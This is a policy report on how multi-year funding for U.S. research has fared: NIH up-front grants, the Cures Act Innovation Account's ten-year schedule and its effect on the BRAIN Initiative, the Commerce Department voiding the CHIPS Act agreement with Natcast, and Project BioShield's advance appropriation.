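Competitive awards are new grants and renewals that had to compete for money. AAMC gives the exact number only for 2026. The 2024 and 2025 numbers are calculated from its percentages, which put 2025 at 19 percent below 2024, and 2026 at 2 percent below.

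Some fields lost more than others. The number of neuroscience grants fell by 37 percent in 2025, partly because of up-front funding, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* (2026). Jeremy Berg, a former NIH institute director, told the magazine that the practice was "sort of a de facto way of cutting the NIH."

However, the fall in total awards overstates the loss of research. A five-year grant appears in the count five times if NIH pays for it yearly, but only once if NIH pays up front. Some of the drop of 7,400 awards between 2024 and 2026 is probably yearly payments that laboratories no longer needed because NIH had already paid them.

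Competitive awards are a better measure of new research, and they recovered almost completely in 2026 even though NIH was still using about twice as much up-front funding as in 2024. The switch to up-front funding probably explains part of the recovery, because grants that NIH had paid for in full in 2025 needed no more money in 2026, and NIH had started fewer grants in 2025 that needed a second payment. Also, 56 percent of the up-front grants in 2026 were exploratory grants lasting up to two years, so paying for them in full cost at most about twice as much as paying for the first year.

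The recovery came late in the year. At the end of March 2026, NIH had made 54 percent fewer competitive awards than at the same point in 2024. A laboratory whose old grant ran out that winter could have lost staff well before the recovery.

### Congress limits the practice

Senators from both parties objected to the new policy in 2025. In its report on the fiscal 2026 bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee warned about the policy's effect on applicants' chances of winning a grant (reprinted in FABBS, *Senate Advances Budgets for Health and Education Agencies*, 2025). Senator Tammy Baldwin, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds NIH, said the policy would mean many fewer grants (Axios, 2025).

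The final fiscal 2026 act capped NIH's spending on grants paid in full up front at the fiscal 2025 amount. The Senate Appropriations Committee presented the cap as a way to stop the White House budget office from making NIH pay for many more grants this way. The cap prevented a further increase but let NIH continue at more than double the 2024 level. NIH ended up just below the cap.

On 5 June 2026, a House subcommittee approved a fiscal 2027 spending bill that would have removed the restriction, according to AAMC's *House Subcommittee Advances FY 2027 HHS Spending Bill*. Four days later, the full Appropriations Committee restored the restriction and then approved the bill by 34 votes to 28. ACT for NIH (2026), an advocacy group that wants larger NIH budgets, praised the restoration because it lets NIH support as many researchers as possible.

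The Senate Appropriations Committee's fiscal 2027 *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* proposes that agencies report every month on each continuing grant whose next payment is more than 14 days late, and explain why. The reports wouldn't replace the missing money, but they would let Congress see gaps in funding while there was still time to act on them.

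The 2026 limit on up-front grants should still apply for now, because stopgaps generally carry over the previous year's conditions.

### The case for deciding every year

Up-front funding makes it harder to stop a project that is going badly. An agency that pays yearly can withhold the next payment and give the money to someone else, but one that has already committed the full amount has to cancel the grant and may not be able to reuse the money. It is not clear how much the yearly review accomplishes at NIH, though, where laboratories do not have to compete against other applicants again for these payments, called noncompeting continuations.

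Some legislators also want more control over the people who choose the grants. In the autumn of 2026, senators including Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Appropriations Committee, were drafting language to keep the White House from influencing NIH grants for political reasons. Roll Call's *Lame-duck effort brewing to protect NIH grantmaking* (2026) reported that Senator John Kennedy, another Republican on the committee, said he would fight it. Kennedy did not want to pass spending bills and then leave the decisions to agency staff, who "ought to have supervision." A legislator with that view would probably object even more to a program that didn't need new money for ten years.

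But a yearly decision lets officials stop a project for reasons unrelated to its quality. In August 2025, the president ordered agencies to have senior political appointees review discretionary grants for consistency with his priorities. A program that funds its grants one year at a time is more exposed to such reviews than one that has already committed the money.

Money that doesn't expire can also sit unused. Chicago Booth Review notes that rollover might encourage officials to put off decisions they would otherwise have to make by September, and that it gives Congress less control over spending. Liebman and Mahoney thought the benefits were worth those risks, but argued that rollover would work only if Congress let agencies keep what they saved and did not cut the next year's budget to match. Otherwise, agencies would probably save nothing.

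## What did the 21st Century Cures Act account deliver over its ten years?

Most of NIH's money lasts one year. From fiscal 2017 to 2026, NIH also had a small account whose money did not expire and whose yearly amounts Congress had set in advance. Congress created the account in December 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act, to support four programs:

- the BRAIN Initiative, which develops tools for studying the brain
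- the Precision Medicine Initiative, whose main project is All of Us, a very large study that follows volunteers' health over time
- cancer research, under the name Cancer Moonshot
- a small program on adult stem cells

The account expired on 30 September 2026 after running for its full ten years, so its whole record is available. Its funding was discretionary, but is easily mistaken for mandatory because the House first passed a bill that would have made it mandatory.

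### From mandatory money to a yearly vote

The House bill of 2015 would have created a fund with $1.86 billion a year in mandatory money for fiscal 2016 to 2020, according to Johnson, Thaul and Bagalman's *H.R. 6* (2015), a Congressional Research Service analysis. NIH would have received $1.75 billion of that each year without another vote. In May 2015 a House committee had approved $10 billion for NIH over the five years, but by July the total had fallen to $8.75 billion. The House passed the bill by 344 votes to 77.

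The Senate was uneasy about so much mandatory spending, and some conservative House Republicans also wanted the money to go through the annual appropriations bills. In *The 21st Century Cures Act*, McCann, who used to run the staff of the House subcommittee that funds health, education and labor, describes the conflict from the appropriators' side. Groups that want predictable funding prefer mandatory money, but the Appropriations Committees resist it because the yearly vote gives them power over agencies.

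In the compromise, supporters got a ten-year schedule and an exemption from spending limits, which McCann thinks made the money "reasonably assured". The committees kept an annual vote, which McCann calls a "fig leaf". The final law scheduled $4.796 billion for NIH over ten years, an average of about $480 million a year, much less than the $1.75 billion a year in the House bill. The law passed the House 392 to 26 and the Senate 94 to 5 (Sarata, 2016, *The 21st Century Cures Act (Division A of P.L. 114-255)*).

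### How the account worked

Section 1001 of the law, which the U.S. Congress enacted as the *21st Century Cures Act* (2016), contains most of the machinery. In fiscal 2026, the last year, the money moved as follows:

1. The law transferred $226 million from the Treasury's general fund to the NIH Innovation Account. NIH could not use it yet, because transferred money "shall remain unavailable" until Congress appropriates it.
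2. Congress appropriated the $226 million in the annual bill for labor, health and education, which became law on 3 February 2026.
3. Congress's scorekeepers subtracted the $226 million from the cost of that bill, so it took up no room under the spending limits.
4. NIH's director could then move the money to the parts of NIH that run the programs. BRAIN's share was $195 million, half for the neurology institute and half for the mental health institute. The other $31 million was for precision medicine, which is funded through the director's own office.
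5. NIH could commit the money at any time, because the appropriation was no-year money, but only to the programs that the law named. The restriction overrode any power to transfer money that NIH had under other laws.

The exemption in the third step applied to Congress's own budget limits as well as to statutory caps. It was still useful in fiscal 2023, when no statutory cap was in force but the Appropriations Committees had to stay within a total.

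In section 1004 of the Act, the U.S. Congress added two accounting rules. The first kept the law's costs and savings off the pay-as-you-go scorecards, the running tallies that can trigger automatic cuts to mandatory programs. Under the second, a bill that cut the Innovation Account would get no credit for reducing mandatory spending. This made the account a less attractive source of money for new programs, which Congress often funds by cancelling money in old ones.

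The Cures Act itself offset its new spending with money from elsewhere in the federal budget. It scheduled $4.796 billion for NIH, $500 million for the Food and Drug Administration, and $1 billion for state grants to fight opioid abuse, all through the same type of account. McCann puts the total at $6.3 billion, with offsets of the same size. The offsets came from Medicare, Medicaid, sales of oil from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, and two parts of the Affordable Care Act, including the Prevention and Public Health Fund, which was itself a long-dated account.

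The law also gave Congress ways to check on the programs. NIH had to consult its outside advisers and submit a ten-year plan within 180 days, then report every year on what it had spent and whether the work was advancing its research priorities. Congress could read those reports before each vote on the next year's money.

### Why Congress released the money every year

By May 2026, Congress had appropriated every dollar that the law authorized for the NIH account, according to the Congressional Research Service. The schedule, in millions of dollars, was:

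| Fiscal year | Whole account | BRAIN | Precision medicine | Cancer | Stem cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 352 | 10 | 40 | 300 | 2 |
| 2018 | 496 | 86 | 100 | 300 | 10 |
| 2019 | 711 | 115 | 186 | 400 | 10 |
| 2020 | 492 | 140 | 149 | 195 | 8 |
| 2021 | 404 | 100 | 109 | 195 | 0 |
| 2022 | 496 | 152 | 150 | 194 | 0 |
| 2023 | 1,085 | 450 | 419 | 216 | 0 |
| 2024 | 407 | 172 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
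| 2025 | 127 | 91 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 226 | 195 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4,796 | 1,511 | 1,455 | 1,800 | 30 |

This is a good record for money that needed ten separate votes, under three presidents and with control of Congress changing hands. The exemption probably explains much of it. If appropriators had refused to release the $226 million in 2026, they would have angered supporters of brain research without freeing any money for other programs or making more room under their bill's limit.

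The account was also small, which must have helped. It provided about 1.1 percent of NIH's budget over the ten years, and 2.3 percent in its largest year. A program that needed several billion dollars a year from the same kind of account would need far larger offsets at the start and might attract more opposition at each vote.

The schedule also acted as a ceiling. The Act scheduled $127 million for the Innovation Account in fiscal 2025, down from $407 million in 2024. The full-year stopgap for 2025 would have repeated the 2024 amount, but Congress wrote in an exception that cut it to the scheduled level. This was the main change Congress made to NIH's funding that year, and it took $280 million from brain research and precision medicine.

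The schedule also did not adjust for inflation. The index that NIH uses for the cost of biomedical research rose by about 29 percent between 2017 and 2026, judging from the Congressional Research Service's figures, so the $226 million provided in 2026 bought about as much research as $175 million would have in 2017.

### What happened to the BRAIN Initiative

The law promised certain sums and those sums arrived. It did not promise that the programs' total budgets would be stable, and BRAIN's total was anything but. BRAIN also receives regular money, which Congress provides through the annual budgets of ten NIH institutes. This table shows both sources, in millions of dollars:

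| Fiscal year | Cures money | Regular NIH money | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 152 | 468 | 620 | |
| 2023 | 450 | 230 | 680 | +10% |
| 2024 | 172 | 230 | 402 | −41% |
| 2025 | 91 | 230 | 321 | −20% |
| 2026 | 195 | 234 | 429 | +34% |
| 2027, if regular money stays level | 0 | 234 | 234 | −45% |

The amounts through 2025 are from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. The 2026 total matches the one in the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

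In 2023, the BRAIN Initiative's Cures Act funding rose by $298 million, as scheduled. Congress cut the program's regular funding by $238 million in the same year, so the total grew by only $60 million. About 80 cents of each additional Cures dollar replaced regular funding. When the Cures funding fell by $278 million the next year, Congress did not restore the regular funding.

In 2023, Congress halved BRAIN's regular funding even though NIH's budget, excluding the Innovation Account, grew by about $1.9 billion, so tight budgets don't explain the cut.

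The exemption made the Cures money easy to release, but it also gave appropriators a reason to cut BRAIN's regular money. Cutting $238 million of the regular money freed that amount for other programs, while cutting the exempt $450 million would have freed nothing. By letting the Cures money cover most of BRAIN's budget for a year, an appropriator could give BRAIN a modest increase and still have more for cancer or Alzheimer's research. That may have seemed reasonable in 2023, when BRAIN's total was still rising, but the law already set the schedule for 2024 and 2025, which showed that the replacement money would soon be gone.

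From 2023 to 2026, the last four years of the schedule, BRAIN received $1.832 billion from regular appropriations and the Cures account combined. Even with the Cures money, this was less than the $1.872 billion it would have received if Congress had kept its regular funding at the 2022 level of $468 million a year. This does not prove that the Cures Act left the program worse off. Without the act, Congress might have cut the regular funding anyway, or never raised it to $468 million. BRAIN had also received $603 million from the account by the end of 2022.

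The 2015 House bill required the new money to "supplement, not supplant" existing funds, but section 1001 of the final law has no such clause. The clause probably wouldn't have protected BRAIN's regular funding. As Johnson and colleagues describe it, the clause referred to funds for the whole health department, so Congress could have complied with it and still cut BRAIN's regular money. A later appropriations act could also have overridden it. A stronger version would have exempted the Cures money from the spending limits only if Congress first gave BRAIN a set amount, say $400 million, in regular appropriations. Congress already used that kind of condition for its exempt money to fight health care fraud. Congress could repeal such a condition too, but while it remained in force, appropriators would gain much less by cutting the regular money.

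### What the drop did to the program

Researchers had known since 2016 that BRAIN's Cures money would fall in 2024, but they did not learn whether Congress would make up the difference until after the fiscal year had begun. BRAIN then had to cancel eight funding opportunities with 2024 deadlines, according to The Transmitter's *Future of BRAIN Initiative funding remains unclear* (2024). Michael Dickinson, a bioengineer at the California Institute of Technology, told the magazine that many of the program's projects are large collaborations that may not fit easily under other kinds of grant.

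NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, tried to restore the money by requesting $680.4 million for BRAIN in 2025, about the same as in 2023. Nearly 150 scientific organizations asked for $740 million. Askham (2025) reported in *U.S. BRAIN Initiative set to lose $81 million this year* that the Senate also sought to return the program to its 2023 level during the budget negotiations, but that the stopgap Congress passed left this out. In the same article, Cory Miller, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, estimated that the program would lose roughly $1 billion by 2026. Measured against a constant $680 million a year, the shortfall from 2024 to 2026 came to about $890 million, so Miller's estimate was a little high.

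Miller also said that BRAIN had learned how to target specific types of cells and circuits. The money would have paid for the next step, finding out how these work together in the human brain, which Miller said is "what's really been shelved."

BRAIN's funding partly recovered in 2026, rising by $108 million. A scheduled increase in Cures Act money provided $104 million of that, and regular appropriations provided only $4 million. After inflation, BRAIN's 2026 funding was still almost 40 percent below its 2022 level.

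The Cures money never expired, so NIH could legally have saved some of the $450 million from 2023 for later years, which might have made the drop in funding less steep. Keeping the budget even at $458 million a year from 2023 to 2026 would have required saving $222 million in 2023. But NIH would have had to cut the program by about a quarter in a year when Congress had just raised its total, and leave a large unobligated balance that Congress could cancel. It would also have had to assume that Congress would not restore the regular money, which proved correct.

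In May 2015, before the law passed, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Francis Collins, then NIH's director, about the best way to increase research funding. Collins agreed that steady annual growth would be better than a larger temporary investment, according to Sarata. They discussed rates from 3.7 percent a year to inflation plus 4 or 5 percent. The schedule Congress adopted gave BRAIN 30 percent of its ten-year total in a single year.

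### Cancer research and All of Us at their end dates

The three large programs lost their Cures money in different ways. Cancer research got most of its money, $1 billion, in the first three years. It then received about $200 million a year until its funding dropped from $216 million in fiscal 2023 to nothing in 2024.

Congress replaced less than half of the lost money across NIH. The Innovation Account fell by $678 million in 2024, while the rest of NIH's budget grew by about $306 million. None of that growth went to BRAIN. The National Cancer Institute's regular appropriation was $7.221 billion in both 2024 and 2025. It rose by $131 million in 2026, but that increase was for the whole institute and was smaller than the $216 million that had ended three years earlier.

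The Precision Medicine Initiative, which includes All of Us, lost most of its Cures money well before the account expired. The funding fell from $419 million in 2023 to $235 million in 2024 and $36 million in 2025, a drop of 91 percent in two years. When the account expired, the initiative lost only the remaining $31 million. In 2025, Congress did not raise the regular appropriation for the NIH director's office, which receives the initiative's Cures money, so if NIH wanted to make up the difference for All of Us that year, it had to find the money elsewhere in its budget.

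A study like All of Us is badly suited to this kind of schedule. Researchers learn more the longer they follow volunteers, and they have to keep in touch with them and maintain their data long after enrollment. A funder can put off buying new microscopes when money is short, but volunteers who drop out may be hard to bring back.

BRAIN lost the most at the final deadline because its Cures money had just risen to $195 million. The increase helped the program recover from its low point in 2025 but made the drop in 2027 much larger.

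### What replaces the money in fiscal 2027

Congress has not extended the exemption, so any replacement for the Cures money now has to compete with everything else in the annual bill. The Senate's version has $209.9 billion in regular discretionary money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, and that total also funds schools, job training and public health. The $195 million for BRAIN would be less than a tenth of a percent of it, but would still have to be taken from other programs.

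The House committee's bill provides no direct funding from the Cures Act, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. It would give NIH $47.4 billion in base funding, according to AAMC. The comparable 2026 figure appears to be the $47.2 billion reported by SfN, which included the $226 million from the Innovation Account. If so, the House bill would more than replace the expired money for NIH as a whole, but the new money would not automatically go to the same programs. The heart, diabetes and infectious disease institutes, for example, would each get about $20 million more. BRAIN would benefit only if Congress assigned some of the regular money to it, as it did with the $4 million in 2026.

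In spring 2026, 150 organizations asked Congress for $468 million in regular money for BRAIN, the same amount it received in 2022. That would double BRAIN's regular money in one year. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* (2026) noted that it would also give the program its largest budget since 2023, even without Cures money. Alice Luo Clayton, a former science adviser to the program who now runs a brain research foundation, told the magazine that the end of the Cures money was expected but was coming at a very uncertain time.

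In early December 2026, BRAIN was two months into its first year without Cures money, and Congress had not yet set its budget for the year. If Congress leaves BRAIN's regular funding at $234 million, the program will have about a third of its 2023 budget.

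## What happened to the CHIPS Act's five years of research money?

The Cures Act gave NIH a ten-year schedule, but Congress still had to release the money every year. In August 2022 Congress removed that step for research on computer chips. The *CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022) appropriated $50 billion to a Commerce Department fund, in yearly installments that needed no further vote. Chip factories were to get $39 billion. The other $11 billion was for research and development, more than twice what the Cures Act gave NIH over ten years.

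The installments ran through fiscal 2026, and the last one arrived in full. But by then the Commerce Department had cancelled an agreement covering about two-thirds of the research money and was looking for new recipients.

### Five installments of no-year money

The schedule, in billions of dollars, was:

| Fiscal year | Factories | Research and development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 19.0 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
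| 2023 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 2024 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| 2025 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| 2026 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Total | 39.0 | 11.0 | 50.0 |

Congress divided the first year's research money among four programs: $2 billion for a new national research center, $2.5 billion for advanced packaging (ways of assembling several chips into one unit) and $500 million for two smaller programs. For each later year, it provided a single sum for all four.

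Every installment was no-year money, so the balance did not expire when the schedule ended on 30 September 2026. In the same law, Congress gave the Defense Department $400 million a year for chip work through fiscal 2027, but each year's money expires on 30 September of that year.

Congress also exempted the fund from nearly every budget limit. The bill began as the annual spending bill for Congress itself, and new mandatory money in an appropriations act normally counts against the Appropriations Committees' total. Congress directed scorekeepers to ignore that rule. It also kept the cost off the pay-as-you-go scorecards, so it did not have to find offsets as it had for the Cures Act. A Senate Commerce Committee summary of the bill called the money "emergency supplemental appropriations", but the White House budget office treats the fund as mandatory.

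The installments still depended on the annual budget, because each year the president had to wait for the regular science and commerce bill to become law before allocating the money. The wait was meant to give Congress a chance to divide the money differently, and for fiscal 2026 it lasted until 23 January 2026. OpenOMB's *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors (CHIPS)*, a copy of the budget office's release schedule, appears to show this delay. An earlier version released only $500 million, and the next released the full fiscal 2026 installment of $6.6 billion. About $1.6 billion of that went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that runs the research programs.

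In the fiscal 2024 appropriations act, Congress used its power to divide the money and assigned up to $3.5 billion of the factory money, without changing the total, to the Secure Enclave, a project to make advanced chips for the military and intelligence agencies. According to *Commerce CHIPS Act Programs*, a 2025 status report by the Commerce Department's inspector general, this was one reason the department dropped a planned competition to fund semiconductor research facilities.

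### The science agencies received only authorizations

The CHIPS Act was one division of a longer law, usually called the CHIPS and Science Act. Another division set higher funding targets for NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science, but it authorized the money without appropriating it. In fiscal 2024, their appropriations fell more than $7 billion short of those targets. The chip fund received its $6.3 billion for that year without another vote in Congress.

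The act's chip division appropriated $200 million over five years for NSF to train semiconductor workers, but the agency's main budget had to go through the annual appropriations bills.

The two parts of the act are useful to compare because the same Congress passed them on the same day and the same president signed them. The authorization gave the science agencies very little protection. When spending caps returned in fiscal 2024, the agencies had to compete for money under them, while the chip fund did not.

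Comparing the chip money with the science targets doesn't show how much direct appropriation contributed to the difference in funding. Congress probably appropriated the chip money directly because it cared more about chips, and it might have funded them well through the annual bills too. The science targets were also easy to vote for because they committed no money, so the shortfall against them overstates how far funding fell below what Congress intended to spend.

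Congress first authorized the chip program's factory subsidies and research center in a defense law for fiscal 2021, but it did not fund them until August 2022, even though many legislators were worried about chip shortages and competition from China.

### A center meant to last for decades

The largest research project was the National Semiconductor Technology Center. Congress told the Secretary of Commerce to establish it and run it as a consortium of government and industry. It was to do research, build prototypes, train workers and invest in start-ups.

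In April 2023, Commerce announced that a new, independent nonprofit would operate the center. The department chose a selection committee, the committee chose a board of trustees, and in October 2023 the trustees incorporated the nonprofit that became Natcast.

The founders of the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC) planned well beyond the five years of appropriations. Natcast's *NSTC Strategic Plan FY2025-2027* (2024) described the center as "an enduring institution" that would last for decades. For *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (2025), Zhang interviewed five people who had served on Natcast's board or overseen it from federal agencies. Some said their inspiration was imec, a Belgian chip research center that began in 1984 with only government money and by 2024 got 75 percent of its budget from industry. A former adviser to the Commerce Department told Zhang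 that the center's independence was partly meant to keep it "separated from the vagaries of annual government funding."

On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to office, Commerce and Natcast signed a funding agreement worth up to $7.4 billion. Manufacturing Dive reported that $6.3 billion was for the center and $1.1 billion was for a facility to test advanced packaging. In the department's announcement, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called the center an "anchor institution".

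The agreement had several features meant to protect Natcast from later governments. They are known mainly from the letter that Lutnick (2025), Raimondo's successor, wrote when cancelling it:

- Natcast would operate the center for ten years.
- Commerce had to pay it every year, and also whenever it met certain milestones.
- The payments would come in advance of the work.
- Commerce could end the agreement only for certain reasons and by certain procedures. Government contracts normally let the government withdraw whenever it chooses, which lawyers call termination for convenience.

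No-year money made a ten-year agreement like this possible.

By the end of January 2025, Commerce had awarded most of the research money, according to Commerce OIG:

| Use | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| National Semiconductor Technology Center | 6,355 |
| Advanced packaging | 1,400 |
| Manufacturing research institute | 285 |
| Measurement research | 252 |
| Small business research | 5 |
| Administration | 215 |
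| Not yet awarded | 2,488 |
| Total | 11,000 |

Almost all of the first line and $1.1 billion of the second were for Natcast.

### Commerce declares the agreement void

On 25 August 2025, Lutnick wrote to Natcast's chief executive, Deirdre Hanford, that the agreement was "void ab initio", meaning it had never had legal force. The Department of Commerce announced that NIST would take over the center immediately. Goetzel, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, described the closure as abrupt, with two weeks' notice.

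A signed agreement would normally have made the money harder to take back, but Lutnick avoided this agreement's limits on termination by taking the position that it had never been valid.

The argument rested on the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which lets an agency set up a corporation "to act as an agency" only if another law specifically authorizes it. Commerce had asked for advice from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch. The office answered orally on 20 August and published its reasoning on 2 September.

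The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025) first considered whether Congress had authorized the nonprofit. Congress had told Commerce to establish a center but not mentioned a corporation to run it. Elsewhere in the CHIPS and Science Act, Congress had explicitly told the Secretary of Energy to create a nonprofit foundation, so the office inferred that the omission was deliberate.

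Commerce could still have been within the law if private citizens had set up Natcast on their own. But the department had picked the selection committee and paid for a 249-page guidebook that included draft bylaws, which Natcast followed closely. One of the trustees had helped plan the center as a senior counselor to the Secretary of Commerce, and later signed the incorporation papers. The office concluded that Commerce had effectively created Natcast, and that Natcast was acting as a government agency.

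The first point is fairly strong. The second is more debatable. The Office of Legal Counsel had earlier advised Commerce informally that the plan was legal, while warning that the question was close. In 2025 it decided that this advice had relied too heavily on side remarks in a 2006 opinion about a trade settlement with Canada. But the stricter view predates this case. The 2025 opinion cites a 1998 letter in which Congress's auditors said that an agency could not avoid the law by having someone else set up the corporation.

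The office was asked only about Natcast's creation. It wrote that a violation could affect the contracts' validity "under certain circumstances", but Lutnick declared all of Natcast's agreements with the department unenforceable. The opinion is the executive branch's own legal advice, not a court ruling.

An agency usually has to consider whether others have relied on its earlier advice. The Office of Legal Counsel gave such reliance little weight because Commerce had told it that Natcast had drawn only $50 million of the $7.4 billion. Natcast's slow start had made it easier to cancel three years after Congress appropriated the first installment.

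### Natcast's reply

Natcast had signed up 200 members for the center in 11 months, including companies and universities. In a letter to them on 4 September, Natcast (2025) answered the charge that it was unaccountable. It said Commerce reviewed its work every week, approved its operating budget and had to approve the release of money for major projects. It also said it had submitted 119 milestones and other required items to the department since April 2024, and had recently received a clean audit.

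The letter did not address the argument about the 1945 law. Its evidence of close supervision may even have helped the other side, because the Office of Legal Counsel considers government control over a corporation's operations when deciding whether the corporation acts as an agency. Less supervision might not have been safer since, as the office noted, giving so much authority to a private body that the department did not control might violate the constitutional limits on delegating government power.

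Natcast also said that it signed its long-term agreement on 30 April 2024, which would make the deal look less like a last-minute maneuver. The two dates probably don't conflict, because Natcast had earlier agreements with Commerce and the department committed the much larger sum in January 2025.

Natcast urged Commerce to use what Natcast had built, and did not ask its members to fight the decision. Four days later, it published a list of its assets for the department or anyone else to use (Natcast, 2025).

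### Where the money went next

Paul Dabbar, the deputy commerce secretary, said the department would still spend the research money, "fully utilizing the dollars appropriated", Zhang reported. With the Natcast agreement gone, the department could redirect up to $7.35 billion. It could also redirect whatever remained of the $2.5 billion it had not awarded by January. Together these could come to almost 90 percent of the research money.

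No-year funding protected the research money from deadlines, which also made it easier for a new administration to reuse. If the money had come from one-year appropriations, much of it would already have expired.

NIST invited proposals for almost any kind of semiconductor research, each asking for at least $10 million, and plans to accept them until 30 September 2029. Dabbar called this the main way Commerce would make awards for the center and its other chip research programs. NIST staff compared the approach to venture capital. They strongly recommended that applicants propose a financial return for taxpayers, and said that winners might have to pay royalties or share revenue.

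Three planned research facilities lost their funding:

- **Albany, New York.** Commerce and Natcast had planned to spend up to $825 million on a center for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique used to print the most advanced chips. They had opened it in July 2025, a month before the cancellation.
- **Arizona.** Natcast had already paid a large team to design the advanced packaging facility.
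- **California.** Natcast would probably owe a penalty for pulling out of its planned design center early, according to one of Zhang's sources.

The factory money was treated differently from the research money. By July 2026, no factory award had been publicly cancelled or reduced, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). But 12 companies with preliminary agreements still had no final award on the public record, and the administration had renegotiated some deals already signed.

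The biggest change was at Intel. In August 2025, the government agreed to pay the company $8.9 billion for a 9.9 percent stake. Of that, $5.7 billion came from Intel's factory award and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave program. Intel no longer had to meet the construction milestones in its original factory agreement. The government gained shares that it might later sell for a profit, but gave up some of its power to make Intel build the factories.

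In January 2026, Commerce signed a nonbinding letter of intent with USA Rare Earth, a minerals and magnet company. The letter proposed $277 million in direct funding and a loan of up to $1.3 billion, also in return for equity. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected that Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to run, was the lead agent for the $1.5 billion USA Rare Earth raised from private investors.

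### The case for and against the change

The administration's best argument is about democratic control. Natcast would have spent billions of public dollars under an agreement that outlasted the government that signed it, and Lutnick accused the previous administration of "purporting to tie future administrations' hands." The agreement was indeed partly meant to do that. Voters had just elected a president with different priorities, and Congress had given the Secretary of Commerce the job of establishing the center. According to one of Zhang's sources, officials in both administrations felt that the department had too little control over Natcast, but a former board member thought it had too much, because the department could veto any of Natcast's programs.

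Lutnick also called Natcast a "slush fund" for Biden loyalists, but the evidence for this is weaker. Many of its leaders had worked for or advised the Biden administration, but Manufacturing Dive found that many also had decades of industry experience. Hanford had spent more than 36 years at Synopsys, which makes chip design software, and one trustee was a former chief executive of Intel. Natcast had also drawn less than 1 percent of the money.

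Critics mostly worry about what kind of research will replace Natcast's. Two former Commerce officials told Zhang they expected Lutnick to fund product development at private companies, in exchange for equity, instead of riskier exploratory research. Others thought Lutnick wanted results before the president's term ended. All the sources had worked with Natcast and may have been inclined to defend it, but NIST's request for financial returns is consistent with their account. Exploratory research rarely produces revenue soon, and competing companies may all benefit from it while none wants to pay for it.

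One of the former officials was less sure that either approach was wrong, and thought the right choice depended on whether the aim was to spend the money and let industry take over or to build an institution to last for decades.

Starting again is difficult under either approach. Natcast laid off most of its staff, and almost everyone at Commerce who had overseen the center left during 2025. A former official estimated that NIST would need 200 to 300 people to carry out Natcast's plans. Another expected that many companies would not take part again after putting years into a project that the government dropped.

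### What Congress had left open

Congress provided the amount it had promised. In March 2025, the president urged it to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act and use whatever was left to reduce the debt, but the fiscal 2026 installment still arrived in January 2026. But the executive branch changed who received most of the research money and, to a large extent, what it was for.

Congress left room for this by specifying less in the CHIPS Act than it had in the Cures Act. The Cures Act named the programs that could use the money and set an amount for each of them every year. The CHIPS Act described the research center in general terms and did not say who should run it or, after the first year, how much it should get. Congress could have removed the main legal argument against Natcast by naming the nonprofit in the law, as it did for the Energy Department's foundation. It could also have written the ten-year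 term and the limits on termination into the statute, where a Secretary of Commerce could not have declared them void.

That might still not have been enough, because Natcast needed the department's approval to start major projects. One of Zhang's sources said the approvals stopped soon after the new administration took office, holding up Natcast's research awards, investment fund and three facilities months before Lutnick wrote the letter.

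## How have other long-dated research and preparedness accounts fared?

The Commerce Department redirected the CHIPS research money, but Congress let every installment arrive. Congress took money from most other programs with long funding promises. Project BioShield is the closest precedent for a decade of preparation. Congress funded it after the terrorist attacks of 2001 to build a stock of vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like AI preparation work, it dealt with a danger that might never arrive, and companies had little reason to pay for such preparation themselves.

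### Project BioShield's ten-year fund

Drug companies told the government that products such as anthrax treatments had almost no commercial market, so the government promised to buy them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could agree to buy a product that still needed up to ten years of development, under a contract that set the quantity and price. HHS could pay up to half of the contract's value as the company passed development milestones, and the rest depended on delivery.

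A promise to buy something in ten years is more believable if Congress has already provided the money, so the homeland security spending act for fiscal 2004 included an advance appropriation of $5.593 billion for fiscal 2004 to 2013. HHS could commit no more than $3.4 billion of it in the first five years, according to *Project BioShield Funding*, an official summary of the terms. The president also had to approve each release of money, and President Bush delegated this to the White House budget office in October 2004.

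By the end of the ten years, the money had gone to the following uses:

| Use | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Products bought under BioShield contracts | about 3,300 | 59% |
| Advanced development of vaccines and drugs | 1,825 | 33% |
| Basic research at NIH's infectious disease institute | 304 | 5% |
| Pandemic influenza | 137 | 2% |
| Cancelled outright | 25 | under 1% |
| Total | 5,593 | |

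Congress cancelled $25 million in its spending acts for fiscal 2004 and 2005, then took nothing for three years. From fiscal 2009 to 2013 it transferred money out of the account every year, $2.266 billion in all. Congress presumably meant the limit on early spending to make the money last, but the limit also made these transfers easier. HHS could not commit more than $3.4 billion before October 2008, so at least $2.1 billion was still uncommitted when the sixth year began.

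A failed contract added to the balance. The first BioShield contract, signed in November 2004, was an $879 million deal with VaxGen for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine within three years. VaxGen missed a milestone, and HHS ended the contract in 2006. The $3.3 billion in completed purchases does not appear to include that contract, so most of its money must have become available again. Paying mainly on delivery protected the government when a contractor failed, but it also meant that money HHS had committed could become uncommitted.

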